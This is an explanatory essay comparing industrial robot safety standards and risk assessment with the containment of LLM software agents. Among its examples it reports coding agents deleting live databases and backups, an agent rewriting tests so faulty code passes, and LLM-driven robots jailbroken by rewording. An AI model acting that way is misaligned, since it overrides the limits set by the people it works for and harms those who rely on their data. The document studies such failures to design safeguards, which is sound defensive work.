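# What industrial robot safety standards can teach about containing software agents

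## Robot cells, their safety standards, and software agents

Industrial robots are programmable machines, most often jointed arms, that weld, lift, cut and assemble in factories. They are strong and fast, and their owners can give them new tasks. Over several decades, engineers have learned how people can work near them safely and have written the results into standards, chiefly ISO 10218. Software agents are language models that run in a loop with tools, credentials and memory, so they can act on computer systems as well as answer questions. They are also fast and general-purpose, and a single sentence can give them a new task. Containing them is much like the robot engineer's problem, so it is worth finding out how much of the engineer's solution applies to them.

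### What an industrial robot is and how it hurts people

Part 2 of the International Organization for Standardization's robot safety standard (ISO, 2025) defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator under automatic control, with at least three programmable axes of movement. The robot consists of an arm, a controller and a means of programming it, usually a handheld unit called a teach pendant. Adding a gripper or welding torch makes it a robot system. Adding the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery makes it a robot application. A robot cell is the application together with the safeguards that protect people from it.

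Robots are dangerous partly because of their energy and partly because they can move unexpectedly. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) manual for inspectors, points out that a robot moves with high energy through a volume far larger than its base. The robot's program may contain movements that occur only rarely, or may call a second program that runs at a different speed, so someone who has watched the arm all morning can wrongly believe they know what it does. OSHA names over-familiarity as the most common problem among people who program, troubleshoot or maintain robots.

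Robert Williams, a 25-year-old Ford employee in Michigan, was the first person known to have been killed by a robot. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), he went up to the third level of an automated storage system in January 1979 to investigate a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* says instead that he was fetching a part by hand because the machine was too slow. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, adds that the robot kept working and that another 30 minutes passed before anyone found him.

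Williams's family claimed that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury found the maker, Litton Systems, liable and awarded $10 million. Litton settled for less, as the Michigan Supreme Court recorded in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), and then tried to recover the money from Ford. Litton alleged that Ford had not put Williams through the training Litton provided, and had let him into the storage area with the lockout off. Lockout means cutting a machine's power and locking the switch so that nobody can turn it back on while a person is inside. Both courts rejected Litton's claim based on indemnity law, without ruling on whether the allegations were true.

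Williams died during a departure from routine, and so have many workers since. Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched the written accounts in a federal census of workplace deaths and found 41 that involved robots between 1992 and 2017. In 32 of them, the robot hit or caught the person while moving under its own power. Maintenance is mentioned in 24, and in 12 of the 17 that describe the maintenance, it was minor: clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. A keyword search of short accounts probably misses some deaths, but older Swedish and Japanese studies that OSHA cites also found that many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, during installation, testing, programming and maintenance.

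In one of OSHA's example accidents, a service worker wiped the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The dirty sensor had been keeping the robot stopped. Once clean, it sent the signal to resume, and the robot continued along its programmed path and struck the worker. A fence separates people from the arm during normal operation, but during repair somebody has to be inside the fence, sometimes with the power on and part of the protection inactive.

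Non-fatal accidents are more common than fatal ones and look different. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. The 54 that involved stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso.

Software agents also have repair periods. A developer debugging an agent may give it an administrator's credentials or turn off the approval prompts for an afternoon. If the robot record applies to agents, these periods deserve more attention than the months of normal operation between them.

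### How the standards fit together

Machine-safety standards come in three types. Type A standards cover principles for all machinery. One of them, ISO 12100, sets out a general method for assessing and reducing risk. Type B standards cover one aspect of safety across many machines, such as the emergency stop, and type C standards cover one kind of machine. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, is type C. Its provisions take precedence where they differ from those of the more general standards, but it still relies heavily on them. *Current Safety Legislation of Food Processing Smart Robot Systems* (2023), a review of the rules for robots in the meat industry, says the most crucial statement in the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 is that designers should follow ISO 12100 in every robot application.

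ISO 10218 has two parts because a robot has no specific task until it is installed for an application. Part 1 is mainly for the manufacturer and covers the robot itself, which ISO (2025) treats as "partly completed machinery". Part 2 is mainly for the integrator, which builds the robot into a working installation, and covers the finished application and the cell around it. The same arm may handle boxes of paper tissues in one factory and hot metal bolts in another, with different risks.

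Both parts date from February 2025 and replace editions from 2011. The largest change concerns collaborative applications, in which people and robots share a space. ISO has moved most of the requirements for these into Part 2 from a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. It has also dropped the term "collaborative robot", because only an application, not a robot by itself, can be tested and approved as collaborative. Part 1 now sorts robots into two classes with different requirements for their safety functions, and adds a test for the maximum force of a Class I robot. Both parts have new cybersecurity requirements, but only where security affects safety, such as when someone could defeat a safeguard by changing a speed limit over the network.

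The standards apply to workplaces that are closed to the public and admit only working adults. Part 2 excludes medical, military and household uses, among others. This restriction is important when judging complaints that robot standards do not fit newer robots.

Standards of this kind are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. In the contractual route OSHA describes, an employer who hires an integrator requires compliance in the statement of work, then verifies it before the robot goes into service, usually at site acceptance. OSHA's chapter predates the 2025 revision, so it tells employers to cite ANSI/RIA R15.06-2012, the American version of the older edition. A company that buys or commissions a software agent could use the same route without waiting for legislation, if it had a standard to cite.

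### Design first, then safeguards, then instructions

The standards put ways of reducing risk in a fixed order. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), lists them as inherently safe design, protective measures and information for use. Suppose a gripper can crush a hand. The designer first asks whether a weaker gripper would do the job. If not, the integrator puts the gripper behind a gate that stops the robot when opened. The manual, warning signs and training cover any remaining risk.

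The order reflects how much each measure depends on things going right later. A gripper designed to be weak stays weak, while a gate has to work every time someone opens it, and a sign works only if a person who may be in a hurry reads, understands and obeys it. OSHA lists time pressure among the sources of robot hazards. The order also puts most of the responsibility on the manufacturer and the integrator. The employer, who supplies training, supervision and protective equipment, comes last. OSHA acknowledges that these last measures are sometimes the best available, as with protective gear against heat.

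The lawsuit over Williams's death was partly about this order. His family said the manufacturer had supplied an unsafe machine. The manufacturer answered that his employer should have trained him and enforced the lockout procedure.

### What a software agent consists of

A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with other software. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of this software, based on experience at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility at Argonne National Laboratory. A *harness* runs the loop, sending the model its task and passing on the model's requests. *Tool servers* hold the code for actions such as searching a logbook or moving an instrument. Memory carries information from one session to the next, logs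 record each tool call with its arguments and result, and an approval step lets a person confirm irreversible actions.

For each action, the harness gives the model the task, the history so far and a list of available tools. If the task calls for images of a sample, the model produces a short structured text that names an image-acquisition tool and gives the locations to scan. This text has no effect on the world until the harness reads it and forwards the request to the tool server, which checks the values, moves the motors, operates the shutter and collects the data from the detector. The result goes back to the model as further input, and the loop starts again. The steps would be the same for an office tool that sends an email or deletes a file.

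Software can check an agent's action after the model proposes it and before a tool executes it. *AgentWall* (2026), a design for agents that run on a user's own computer, uses an interceptor to send each proposed action to a policy engine, a set of rules that people can inspect. The policy engine allows the action, denies it or asks the user.

Containing an agent means keeping its effects within limits set beforehand, whatever text the model produces. Training a model to behave well makes it less likely to request harmful actions, while containment limits the effects when it still does. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the usual means: credentials that give access only to what the task needs, permissions for each tool, spending caps, sandboxes (isolated computing environments), dry runs and human approval for irreversible steps. It also notes that strict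 rules block some harmless actions and that human approval is slow and costs money.

Unlike a robot arm, a software agent can start other agents and processes, so the limits must also cover whatever it starts. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper on large populations of interacting agents, proposes a sandbox for each agent inside a larger one for them all. It adds that a stop mechanism must track every sub-process an agent has started or delegated to another agent.

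In robot terms, an agent's tools are the arm and gripper, the harness is something like the controller, and the model writes the task program while the machine is running. An integrator can read a welding program before anyone switches the robot on, but most of an agent's program does not exist yet at that point. *ProbGuard* (2025) draws the same contrast between conventional software, which follows explicit specifications and fixed control logic, and agents, which interpret goals and put together their own plans.

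### Who has compared the two fields

Few authors have gone through the robot standards clause by clause with software agents in mind. Several have borrowed single ideas from them, and they most often agree that the safety layer should not depend on the model.

Barez, a researcher at Oxford, and colleagues tested robots that take their instructions through language models. The robots refused plainly malicious commands but stopped refusing when the team reworded the requests, and one commercial robot dog then picked out crowds as places for an explosive. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) concludes that robots need safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that robot arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake.

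Engineers who build agents have arrived at much the same rule. Du and colleagues write, "Do not rely on the agent to enforce physical safety boundaries," and want the limits in firmware, in the control library or in the tool's own code. They add that the agent's memory of an approval must never replace the authorization record. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) treats robots and web-browsing agents together because both act on the world using inputs nobody can fully predict. It recommends a fast protective layer close to the machinery, with hard limits that apply regardless of what the planner above it produces. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) uses a language model to help write a robot's safety requirements, but only at the design stage. Deterministic code makes the safety decision while the robot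 runs.

This agreement seems well founded. It does leave open what the independent layer should check, and here the borrowing gets harder. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes, for agents built on language models, a device from robot control called a control barrier function. In its usual form this is a function *h* of the machine's state *x*, with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 wherever the state is safe. A filter accepts only commands that keep *h* from falling too fast as it nears zero, and of these it picks the one closest to what the planner asked for:

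minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here *u*<sub>des</sub> is the planner's command, *u* is the corrected one, and α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. If the planner commands the arm to move towards a person at one metre per second, the filter may reduce the speed to 0.4 metres per second. The method needs a way to measure how far apart two commands are and a model of what each will do, and both are available for robot motion. But a request to delete a customer's record has no slightly safer version, so for many of an agent's actions the filter could only allow or block the request, which a policy engine already does.

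The sharpest disagreement is over the cell itself. In *Rethinking robotic safety*, Sharif (2026) argues that fixed fences worked while robots were predictable and stationary, but become a bottleneck once robots learn and move about. The proposed alternative is a "virtual" cage, a safety envelope that software redraws in real time. Sharif is a founder of 3Laws, a robot safety company, and has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Barez, who has no such stake, argues similarly that industrial standards were designed for arms whose paths engineers could map, and that no one can build a physical cage around a machine whose behaviour emerges as it operates.

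Both are right that the new robots do not fit the old cells, but only partly right about the cause. Engineers size a fence from the arm's reach and from limiting devices that stop the arm at a boundary independently of its program, so a factory can reprogram a robot without moving the fence. An arm controlled by an erratic AI model would be just as well confined, as long as it stayed bolted to the floor. But robots now walk, and they work in kitchens and hospital wards, which ISO 10218 never covered. A cell can confine a robot that behaves unpredictably, but only if engineers know the robot's reach and someone controls where people are.

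A software agent's unpredictability is no reason to give up on enclosing it. But the agent's reach depends on networks and credentials that can change while it works, which makes enclosure harder.

### A test for each measure

Whether a robot safety measure is worth copying depends on what it does, what it assumes about the machine, and whether that assumption holds for a software agent. If the assumption holds, the measure carries over. If it holds only under certain conditions, the measure carries over in part, and someone has to arrange and maintain those conditions. If no arrangement can make it hold, the measure fails, even if its name is familiar in computing.

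The three-step order of risk reduction also applies to software agents. It ranks measures by how little they rely on anyone's later conduct, and it rests on two assumptions. The first is that a designer can remove some hazards before the machine runs. This is true of agents, since one without a credential for the payroll system is like a robot with a weak gripper, provided it cannot get the credential elsewhere. The second is that written information is the weakest protection because it works only if the reader complies. This applies even more strongly to agents than to robots. Robot manuals and warning signs address people, whereas much of the written information around an agent tells the model itself what it must not do, so the protection depends on compliance by the system it is meant to contain. Instructions in a prompt therefore belong at the bottom of the order.

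## Defining the job and assessing the risk

Robot engineers have to identify a hazard before they can design it out or put a gate in front of it. They do this by describing the job in detail, listing everything people will do around the machine, and rating what could go wrong during each task. ISO 10218 requires this risk assessment, and the choice of every later safeguard depends on it.

### Two jobs to assess

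Suppose a company wants a robot arm to lift boxes off a warehouse conveyor and stack them on pallets. A fence surrounds the arm, and its gate has an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the gate. Several times a shift, a box jams on the conveyor and an operator goes in to free it.

Pallet-stacking machines have killed and injured workers who were dealing with a jam or a misplaced bag. In March 1996 a worker at a soft drink plant in Mankato, Minnesota, went in to clear a jam through the one opening that had no interlock. According to OSHA's *Employee killed when crushed by pallet lift*, the computer tried to reset its cycle while the worker was inside, and the lift came down. *Worker Dies After Being Crushed By A Soft Drink Palletizer Lift* (1996), an investigation by NIOSH, the US workplace safety institute, appears to cover the same death. It describes a machine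 with an interlocked gate that people could also enter by removing two safety chains. OSHA's *Employee injured when palletizer actuates unexpectedly* records a 1987 case at a sugar company, where a worker straightened a bag that had apparently been blocking a light beam, and the machine started up.

Suppose a software company wants an agent to fix bugs. The agent reads a bug report, changes the code and runs the tests. It installs any packages the fix needs, which are ready-made code that other people publish. It then deploys the result to a test server, where staff try it out. The company does not want the agent to touch the live system that its customers use.

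### From intended use to a list of hazards

OSHA sets out the assessment in seven steps, based on a method from the Robotic Industries Association (RIA), a trade group. A team carries out the steps, led by someone who knows both the process and the method. OSHA recommends that the team include the workers the robot could hurt.

The team starts by writing down the intended use, including the normal and unusual sequences of work, what people will do with the machine, and the space in which the arm will move. It also considers misuse, though ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers only misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee. For example, an integrator can foresee that an operator in a hurry will duck under the conveyor if the gate is on the far side of the cell.

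The second step is to list the tasks of everyone who comes near the cell, including passers-by and people whose work has nothing to do with the robot. OSHA gives the example of changing a lamp above the cell. The team can leave out trivial tasks, such as collecting tools.

For each task, the team then lists the hazards. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) summarises the terms that ISO 12100 uses. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy arm moving fast. A hazardous situation arises when a person is exposed to the hazard, for example by standing within the arm's reach. Harm is the injury that may follow. An arm swinging in an empty cell is still a hazard, but it can't hurt anyone until someone comes in, which is why much robot safeguarding reduces exposure without making the arm weaker.

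### Rating and reducing the risk

In the fourth step, the team rates each pair of task and hazard for severity, exposure and avoidance, as Plant Services' *Robotics safety gets an upgrade* (2016) explains. Severity is serious if the injury is normally irreversible, moderate if normally reversible, and minor if first aid is enough. Exposure is high, low or prevented. Avoidance is likely, not likely or not possible, depending on whether the person could sense the danger and get clear.

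Assessors can easily overestimate a person's chance of avoiding harm. NIOSH's *Worker Killed when Caught Inside a Palletizer Hoist Area* (2007) describes a death at an ice cream factory in Massachusetts. A machine operator had apparently gone into the hoist area to adjust a pallet when the hoist began to rise. A co-worker heard the shouts and ran to press an emergency stop, but the hoist still crushed the operator.

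A matrix combines the three ratings into a risk level between negligible and very high, and that level also determines how reliable any safety function has to be. The Czech Technical University in Prague teaches a simpler matrix that uses only severity and frequency, in which an event of mild severity is a high risk if it is frequent and a low risk if it is rare. The university's pallet-stacking example counts as frequent because the worker has to position the pallet in every cycle.

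The team first rates the risks as if the machine had no safeguards. Plant Services reports that some users of an earlier version of the method skipped this step and went straight to a table meant for use after the first risk reduction, so they never established how dangerous the machine was without safeguards.

The fifth step is to choose measures. Occupational Health & Safety's *A Simplified Method for Determining Residual Risk in RIA TR R15.306-2016* (2018) works out which ratings each kind of measure can improve. Eliminating a hazard reduces severity and exposure to their lowest values. Substituting a lesser hazard reduces only severity. A safeguard such as an interlocked gate changes exposure to "prevented" but does not change severity. Emergency stops, warnings and training improve only avoidance, by one level, and the team may use them only after other measures have reduced the risk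 to low or negligible.

A short assessment of the box-stacking cell might look like this, with illustrative ratings. Severity (S) and avoidance (A) are rated from 1 (best) to 3, and exposure (E) from 0 to 2. Once exposure is 0, avoidance no longer matters.

| Task | Hazard | Who is at risk | Before | Main measure | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a jam | Arm or pallet lift crushes someone | Operator | S3, E2, A2 | Interlocked gate, with no other way in | S3, E0 |
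| Change the lamp above the cell | Arm strikes someone on a ladder | Electrician | S3, E1, A2 | Move the lamp outside the fence | S3, E0 |
| Walk past the cell | Arm throws a badly gripped box | Passer-by | S2, E2, A3 | Panels strong enough to stop a box | S2, E0 |
| Clean the gripper | Sharp edge cuts a hand | Cleaner | S2, E1, A1 | Gripper with rounded edges | S1, E1, A1 |

Clearing a jam is still rated S3 after the team adds the gate, because the arm behind it is as dangerous as before. If there is a second way in, as there was in Minnesota, anyone who uses it faces the original risk.

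In the last two steps, team members check the ratings individually, meet to settle their differences, sign the document and train the workers on it. Somebody then has to watch the work. If a measure doesn't work, or people have stopped following it, OSHA wants the work to stop at once and the team to revise the assessment.

### The same procedure for the coding agent

The ratings need some adapting for an agent. Severity already depends on whether an injury is reversible, so for the agent it can depend on whether someone can undo the damage. Exposure becomes how often the agent is able to cause the harm, and avoidance becomes the chance that someone notices in time to prevent it. As with the robot, the first round of assessment leaves out the safeguards, here the sandbox and the approval prompts.

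| Task | Hazard | Who is at risk | Before | Main measure | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | Agent rewrites a test so that faulty code passes | Users of the software | S2, E2, A2 | Agent can read the tests but not change them | S2, E0 |
| Install a package | Package contains hostile code that steals credentials | The company and its customers | S3, E2, A3 | Agent can install only packages the company has vetted | S3, E1, A3 |
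| Deploy to the test server | Agent overwrites the live database by mistake | Customers | S3, E1, A3 | Agent has no means of access to the live system | S1, E0 |
| Try out the fix | Faulty code exposes copied customer records | People named in the records | S3, E2, A3 | Test server holds only invented records | S1, E2, A3 |

Even this short assessment shows that installing packages is the worst of the remaining risks, since vetting will miss some hostile code, and that replacing the customer records takes little effort and removes a serious risk. It also rules out relying on a line in the prompt as the main protection for the live system, because RIA does not accept information for use as the main protection against a serious risk.

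However, severity is less stable for an agent than for a robot. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding agent that reportedly used its access to cloud infrastructure to delete the live database of a company called PocketOS and its backups. A deleted database can be restored only if a backup survives, so an agent that can also reach the backups can turn a moderate harm into a serious one. A robot arm, by contrast, cannot change whether a broken wrist will heal. The team assessing the risk therefore has to rate severity on the assumption that the agent will damage everything it can reach, including anything needed for recovery.

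### Why a robot or a model cannot be safe by itself

The assessment covers tasks, people and surroundings, none of which are known when a robot leaves the factory. The 2025 standard therefore uses "collaborative" to describe only applications, not robots. A lightweight arm may be harmless when it bumps into someone, but not if the integrator has fitted it with a knife. OSHA warns that even harmless-looking robots that can carry only 3 kilograms can be part of very dangerous applications. It also calls for separate assessments of identical machines in the same plant, because one may be next to a wall and the other next to a walkway.

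The protection need not be part of the robot either. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) points out that a robot cell can do without a fence. A scanner that detects people can make a cell with an ordinary arm safe. A cell can still be dangerous if its arm is sold as safe around people. Nelson Shea works for a robot manufacturer and has led international work on the standards for collaborative robots.

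The same reasoning applies to language models. A model without tools cannot delete a database, but it can once it has a deployment tool and an administrator's key. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a model, its tools, the environment they run in, and the authority it holds, and traces the risk to authority beyond what the task requires. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly attributes a large share of an agent's risk to how its deployer configures it.

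Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general case in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*. One of their examples is phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone a link to a harmful web page. The email may look ordinary. The harm is in the linked page, which is not part of the model's input, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They are mainly concerned with people who misuse models, and they say their argument is weaker for other kinds of failure. They also accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

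A reply, *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the deployment, and that ruling out either is unhelpful. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish these two kinds of work in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Downstream safety concerns a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on a particular type of road, while upstream safety concerns what a model might do in any context, such as evading human control.

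*Boiling the Frog* has evidence for both sides. Bisconti and colleagues gave nine models the same office workspace and three tools for listing, reading and writing files. A simulated user asked for harmless edits first and for something risky later, such as weakening an approval rule. The team counted a failure only if the agent put a file into an unsafe state. The overall failure rate was 44.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did worst, at 92.9%. Because all nine had the same tools and setting, that difference must come from the models. Gemini also remained highly vulnerable in two other harnesses. On the other hand, one change of harness cut GPT-5.3's failure rate to 3.8%, although the agent then did less of the harmless work too.

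So some of the danger does come with the model, wherever it is used. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, warns that a flaw in a widely used model affects every agent built on it.

Part 1 of the robot standards exists because some properties of a robot, such as its maximum force, matter in any application, and the integrator needs to know them. Test results can provide the same kind of information about a model. A model that fails badly in a test like *Boiling the Frog* is a poor choice for any agent that edits important files. A model that does well still needs to be assessed with the tools and credentials it will have, just as a force-limited arm needs to be assessed with its gripper.

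### Who is responsible for what

The manufacturer assesses the robot and tells the integrator what the robot can do. The integrator assesses the application, documents the results before the cell goes into service, and passes them to the employer. Nelson Shea advises employers to check that they also receive a handbook covering the whole cell, its intended use, its limits of motion and the training it requires. The employer confirms that the measures are in place, trains the workers, and keeps checking that nobody has altered the safety settings.

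Plant Services explains why so much of the work of reducing risk falls to the early stages. Suppliers choose the design and components, while users have to work with what they receive, and reducing a risk costs far more once the equipment is on site. Even so, the user's check may reveal hazards the supplier could not have known about, such as a neighbouring machine.

These duties apply to any company that integrates a robot, even if it does not call itself an integrator. Many companies buy a robot and build the cell themselves, and Nelson Shea warns that they may wrongly think Part 2 does not apply to them.

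For an agent, the manufacturer is the company that develops the model, the integrator is whoever puts the model in a harness and connects it to tools and credentials, and the user is the organisation that puts the agent to work. In the PocketOS case, the model was Anthropic's Claude, and the agent came from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. But whoever gives an agent access to a company's cloud infrastructure is also doing an integrator's work. With the bug-fixing agent, this may be a single developer who installs a ready-made tool and pastes in a key. Under the robot rules, that developer would have to give the company a documented risk assessment before the agent's first task, but probably doesn't know that they have become an integrator.

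It is less clear who should pay when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor call the question of responsibility for misuse "extremely messy" and think developers should morally bear some of the cost, but they see no legal way to make developers do so. Dividing duties as the robot standards do would at least establish who had to look for the hazard in advance.

### Open-ended tasks and distant victims

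The procedure assumes that a team can list the tasks, but no team can do this for a general-purpose agent, because users can ask for anything they can put into words. Even the bug-fixing agent chooses its own intermediate steps. If someone asks it to fix a slow page, it may reorganise a database, which nobody had listed as a task. *How are AI agents used?* adds that some agents build new tools for themselves, so the range of things they can do grows without any human effort.

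Robotics has not solved this problem either. According to *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment* (2025), ISO 12100 and European machinery rules lack guidance on assessing intelligent robots.

One response is to assess each command as it arrives. Obi and colleagues built a system called SafeGate for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. A language model checks the command, the surroundings and information about the user for hazards. The system then matches each hazard to a library of human-written templates and applies fixed rules to decide whether to authorise the command, reject it or ask for more information. If a hazard matches no template, the system will not proceed until someone writes one.

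Refusing to proceed on an unfamiliar hazard is a sound default that software agents could copy. But SafeGate has two weaknesses as a substitute for a prior assessment. Its fixed rules can act only on hazards that the language model has identified, so the decision still depends on a model. It also prompts the user to write the missing template, which gives the integrator's job to the person least likely to be trained for it.

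Listing what the agent can affect is often more practical than listing what people may ask of it. The bug-fixing agent may receive any number of requests, but it has four or five tools and a few credentials, and a team can work out the worst that each would allow. *How are AI agents used?* supports this approach, since it attributes past incidents to tools that could take irreversible actions, such as sending emails or modifying databases. The approach works poorly with very general tools. A command line with full access to a computer, for example, can do almost anything the computer can, so its possible effects are hard to list.

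Another difficulty is that a software agent can harm people far from where it is used. A robot can injure only people within its reach or within range of something it throws, and ISO 10218 assumes that they are working adults in a place closed to the public. The integrator can therefore identify them, train them and put a fence between them and the arm. But Bisconti and colleagues describe a case in which a coding agent made by Replit reportedly deleted a live database, affecting the records of more than 1,200 executives and companies. Those affected had no way to foresee the danger or avoid it.

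This weakens two of the three ratings, avoidance and severity. Avoidance is "not possible" for nearly everyone the agent could harm at a distance, so it no longer separates greater risks from lesser ones. The operator's chance of noticing and reversing a mistake can stand in for avoidance, but that depends on the company's monitoring and backups rather than on the person at risk. RIA's top severity grade, S3, is an irreversible injury, and the scale doesn't account for how many people are harmed, so losing one customer's records and losing a million customers' records could both be S3. An assessment of an agent needs a separate entry for how many people a single failure could affect.

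### Assessing each deployment

The obvious remedy is to assess each deployment separately and narrow what each agent may do until the assessment is manageable. Robot integrators likewise define one job for an arm, assess it, and reassess when the job changes, rather than trying to prove the arm safe for every job.

The objection to assessing agents this way is the time it takes. *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment* notes that practitioners already criticise risk assessments as time-consuming. A robot cell may do the same work for years after its assessment, but a developer can set up an agent in an afternoon and give it a new tool the next day. If every change required a team, a meeting and a set of signatures, most developers would ignore the procedure.

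But most changes to an agent's work do not alter what it can reach. A company could assess one configuration, meaning a particular model with its harness, tools and credentials, and then use it for any number of bugs. If the company added a tool, widened a credential or adopted a new version of the model, it would need to reassess the affected rows of the table. OSHA similarly asks for a review of the documents after any change to a robot application, and lets teams split long assessments into smaller ones.

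Narrowing the use also makes an agent less useful, as the GPT-5.3 result suggests. The bug-fixing agent seems to lose little, because it needs no access to customer records or the live system to do its job. The company has to enforce the narrow use through the agent's permissions and not just describe it in the prompt.

The assessment procedure therefore suits agents with a defined job and a fixed set of specific tools, but not an assistant that has a web browser, an email account and a payment card and takes requests on any subject. No team could list every task such an assistant might be given, but it can still check how much money is on the card, whom the assistant can email and which accounts the browser is logged in to, and remove whatever it would not want the assistant to misuse.

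## Limiting what the machine can do

Once a team has found the hazards, it should first try making the machine weaker. Robot engineers have worked out how weak a machine must be for people to touch it safely. Agent builders can copy much of the design work, but they have no comparable measurements to base it on.

### Making a robot weak enough to touch

OSHA describes two ways to keep contact between robots and people harmless. One is to build an arm that carries so little, or moves so slowly, that it lacks the energy to injure anyone. The other is to give a stronger arm force sensors in its joints and a safety controller that slows or stops it in time to prevent injury. The 2025 standard makes the first option easier. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, it sets lower requirements for the control systems of Class I robots, which are too weak to pose a significant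 hazard.

Smaller changes help too, such as rounded corners, smooth covers and springs that give way. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) measured 2,250 collisions with three robot arms and found that a padded skin reduced the force of brief impacts by about 40%.

The standards call this method power and force limiting. They set separate limits for brief contact, in which the arm bumps into a body part that is free to move away, and clamping, in which the arm traps the body part against something solid, such as a table, and keeps pressing. People tolerate a short load better than a lasting one, so the limit for brief contact is at least twice the limit for clamping. For the back of the hand, the limits are 280 newtons during the first half-second and 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram object, after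 that.

Pressure limits also apply and matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, while force limits are usually the deciding factor for broad or padded surfaces. OSHA advises integrators to prevent any contact with the face, temples or throat.

### Where the limits come from

The pressure limits for clamping come from a University of Mainz study that tested 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults to find the pressure at which pain began (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*). The force limits have a weaker basis. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) describe the limits for impacts and for clamping by blunt surfaces as preliminary estimates from earlier literature.

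The limits nevertheless went unchanged from ISO/TS 15066, the older technical specification, into Annex M of the 2025 standard. ISO labels that annex "informative", so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. Builders in Europe still have a strong reason to follow the whole standard. In September 2026 the European Commission listed both parts of it as harmonised standards, and IBF Solutions explains that builders who apply them can presume they meet whichever safety requirements of EU machinery law the standards cover.

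Behrens and colleagues tested 112 volunteers to find better force limits. For clamping, an operator turned a crank that pressed a block or foam pad against the skin until the volunteer flipped a switch to signal slight pain. For impacts, a pendulum struck the volunteer a little faster each time until it hurt. For the back of the hand, the team proposes limits of 150 newtons for clamping and 250 for impact, fairly close to the existing 140 and 280.

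People can feel pain below these limits. The team set its own limits at the 75th percentile of people's pain thresholds, the level that ISO/TS 15066 uses for its pressure limits, so about three people in four would feel slight pain before the load reached the limit. Another volunteer study, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, also found pain starting below the ISO/TS 15066 values. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts only at about three times the limits for pain.

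### From a force to a speed

An integrator can't set the force of a collision directly but can limit the robot's speed. ISO/TS 15066 converts a limit on force into a limit on speed by treating the collision as two masses with a spring between them. Zanella and colleagues derive the conversion step by step.

The robot, with effective mass *m*<sub>R</sub>, moves at speed *v* towards a body part of mass *m*<sub>H</sub> that is at rest. The body's soft tissue acts as a spring of stiffness *k*. The spring shortens until both masses move at the same speed, and at that moment the force reaches its peak. Because momentum is conserved, the shared speed is

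*v*\* = *m*<sub>R</sub>*v* / (*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>)

The moving masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference is

½*m*<sub>R</sub>*v*² − ½(*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>)*v*\*² = ½*mv*², where *m* = *m*<sub>R</sub>*m*<sub>H</sub> / (*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>)

Here *m* is the combined effective mass of robot and body part, which is always less than the lighter of the two. The missing energy is in the compressed spring, and a spring pushing back with force *F* holds *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the speed limit:

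½*mv*² = *F*²/2*k*, so *v* = *F* / √(*k* × *m*)

For example, an empty arm with 30 kilograms of moving parts has an effective mass of 15 kilograms, because the specification counts half the moving mass plus any load. A human hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms, and the back of it has a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, or 75,000 newtons per metre. The combined mass is 15 × 0.6 / 15.6, or 0.577 kilograms, so the speed limit is 280 / √(75,000 × 0.577), or about 1.35 metres per second, which is roughly walking pace. At that speed, the tissue absorbs about half a joule and compresses by just under 4 millimetres. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, list similar limits of 1.25 to 1.29 metres per second for four commercial robots.

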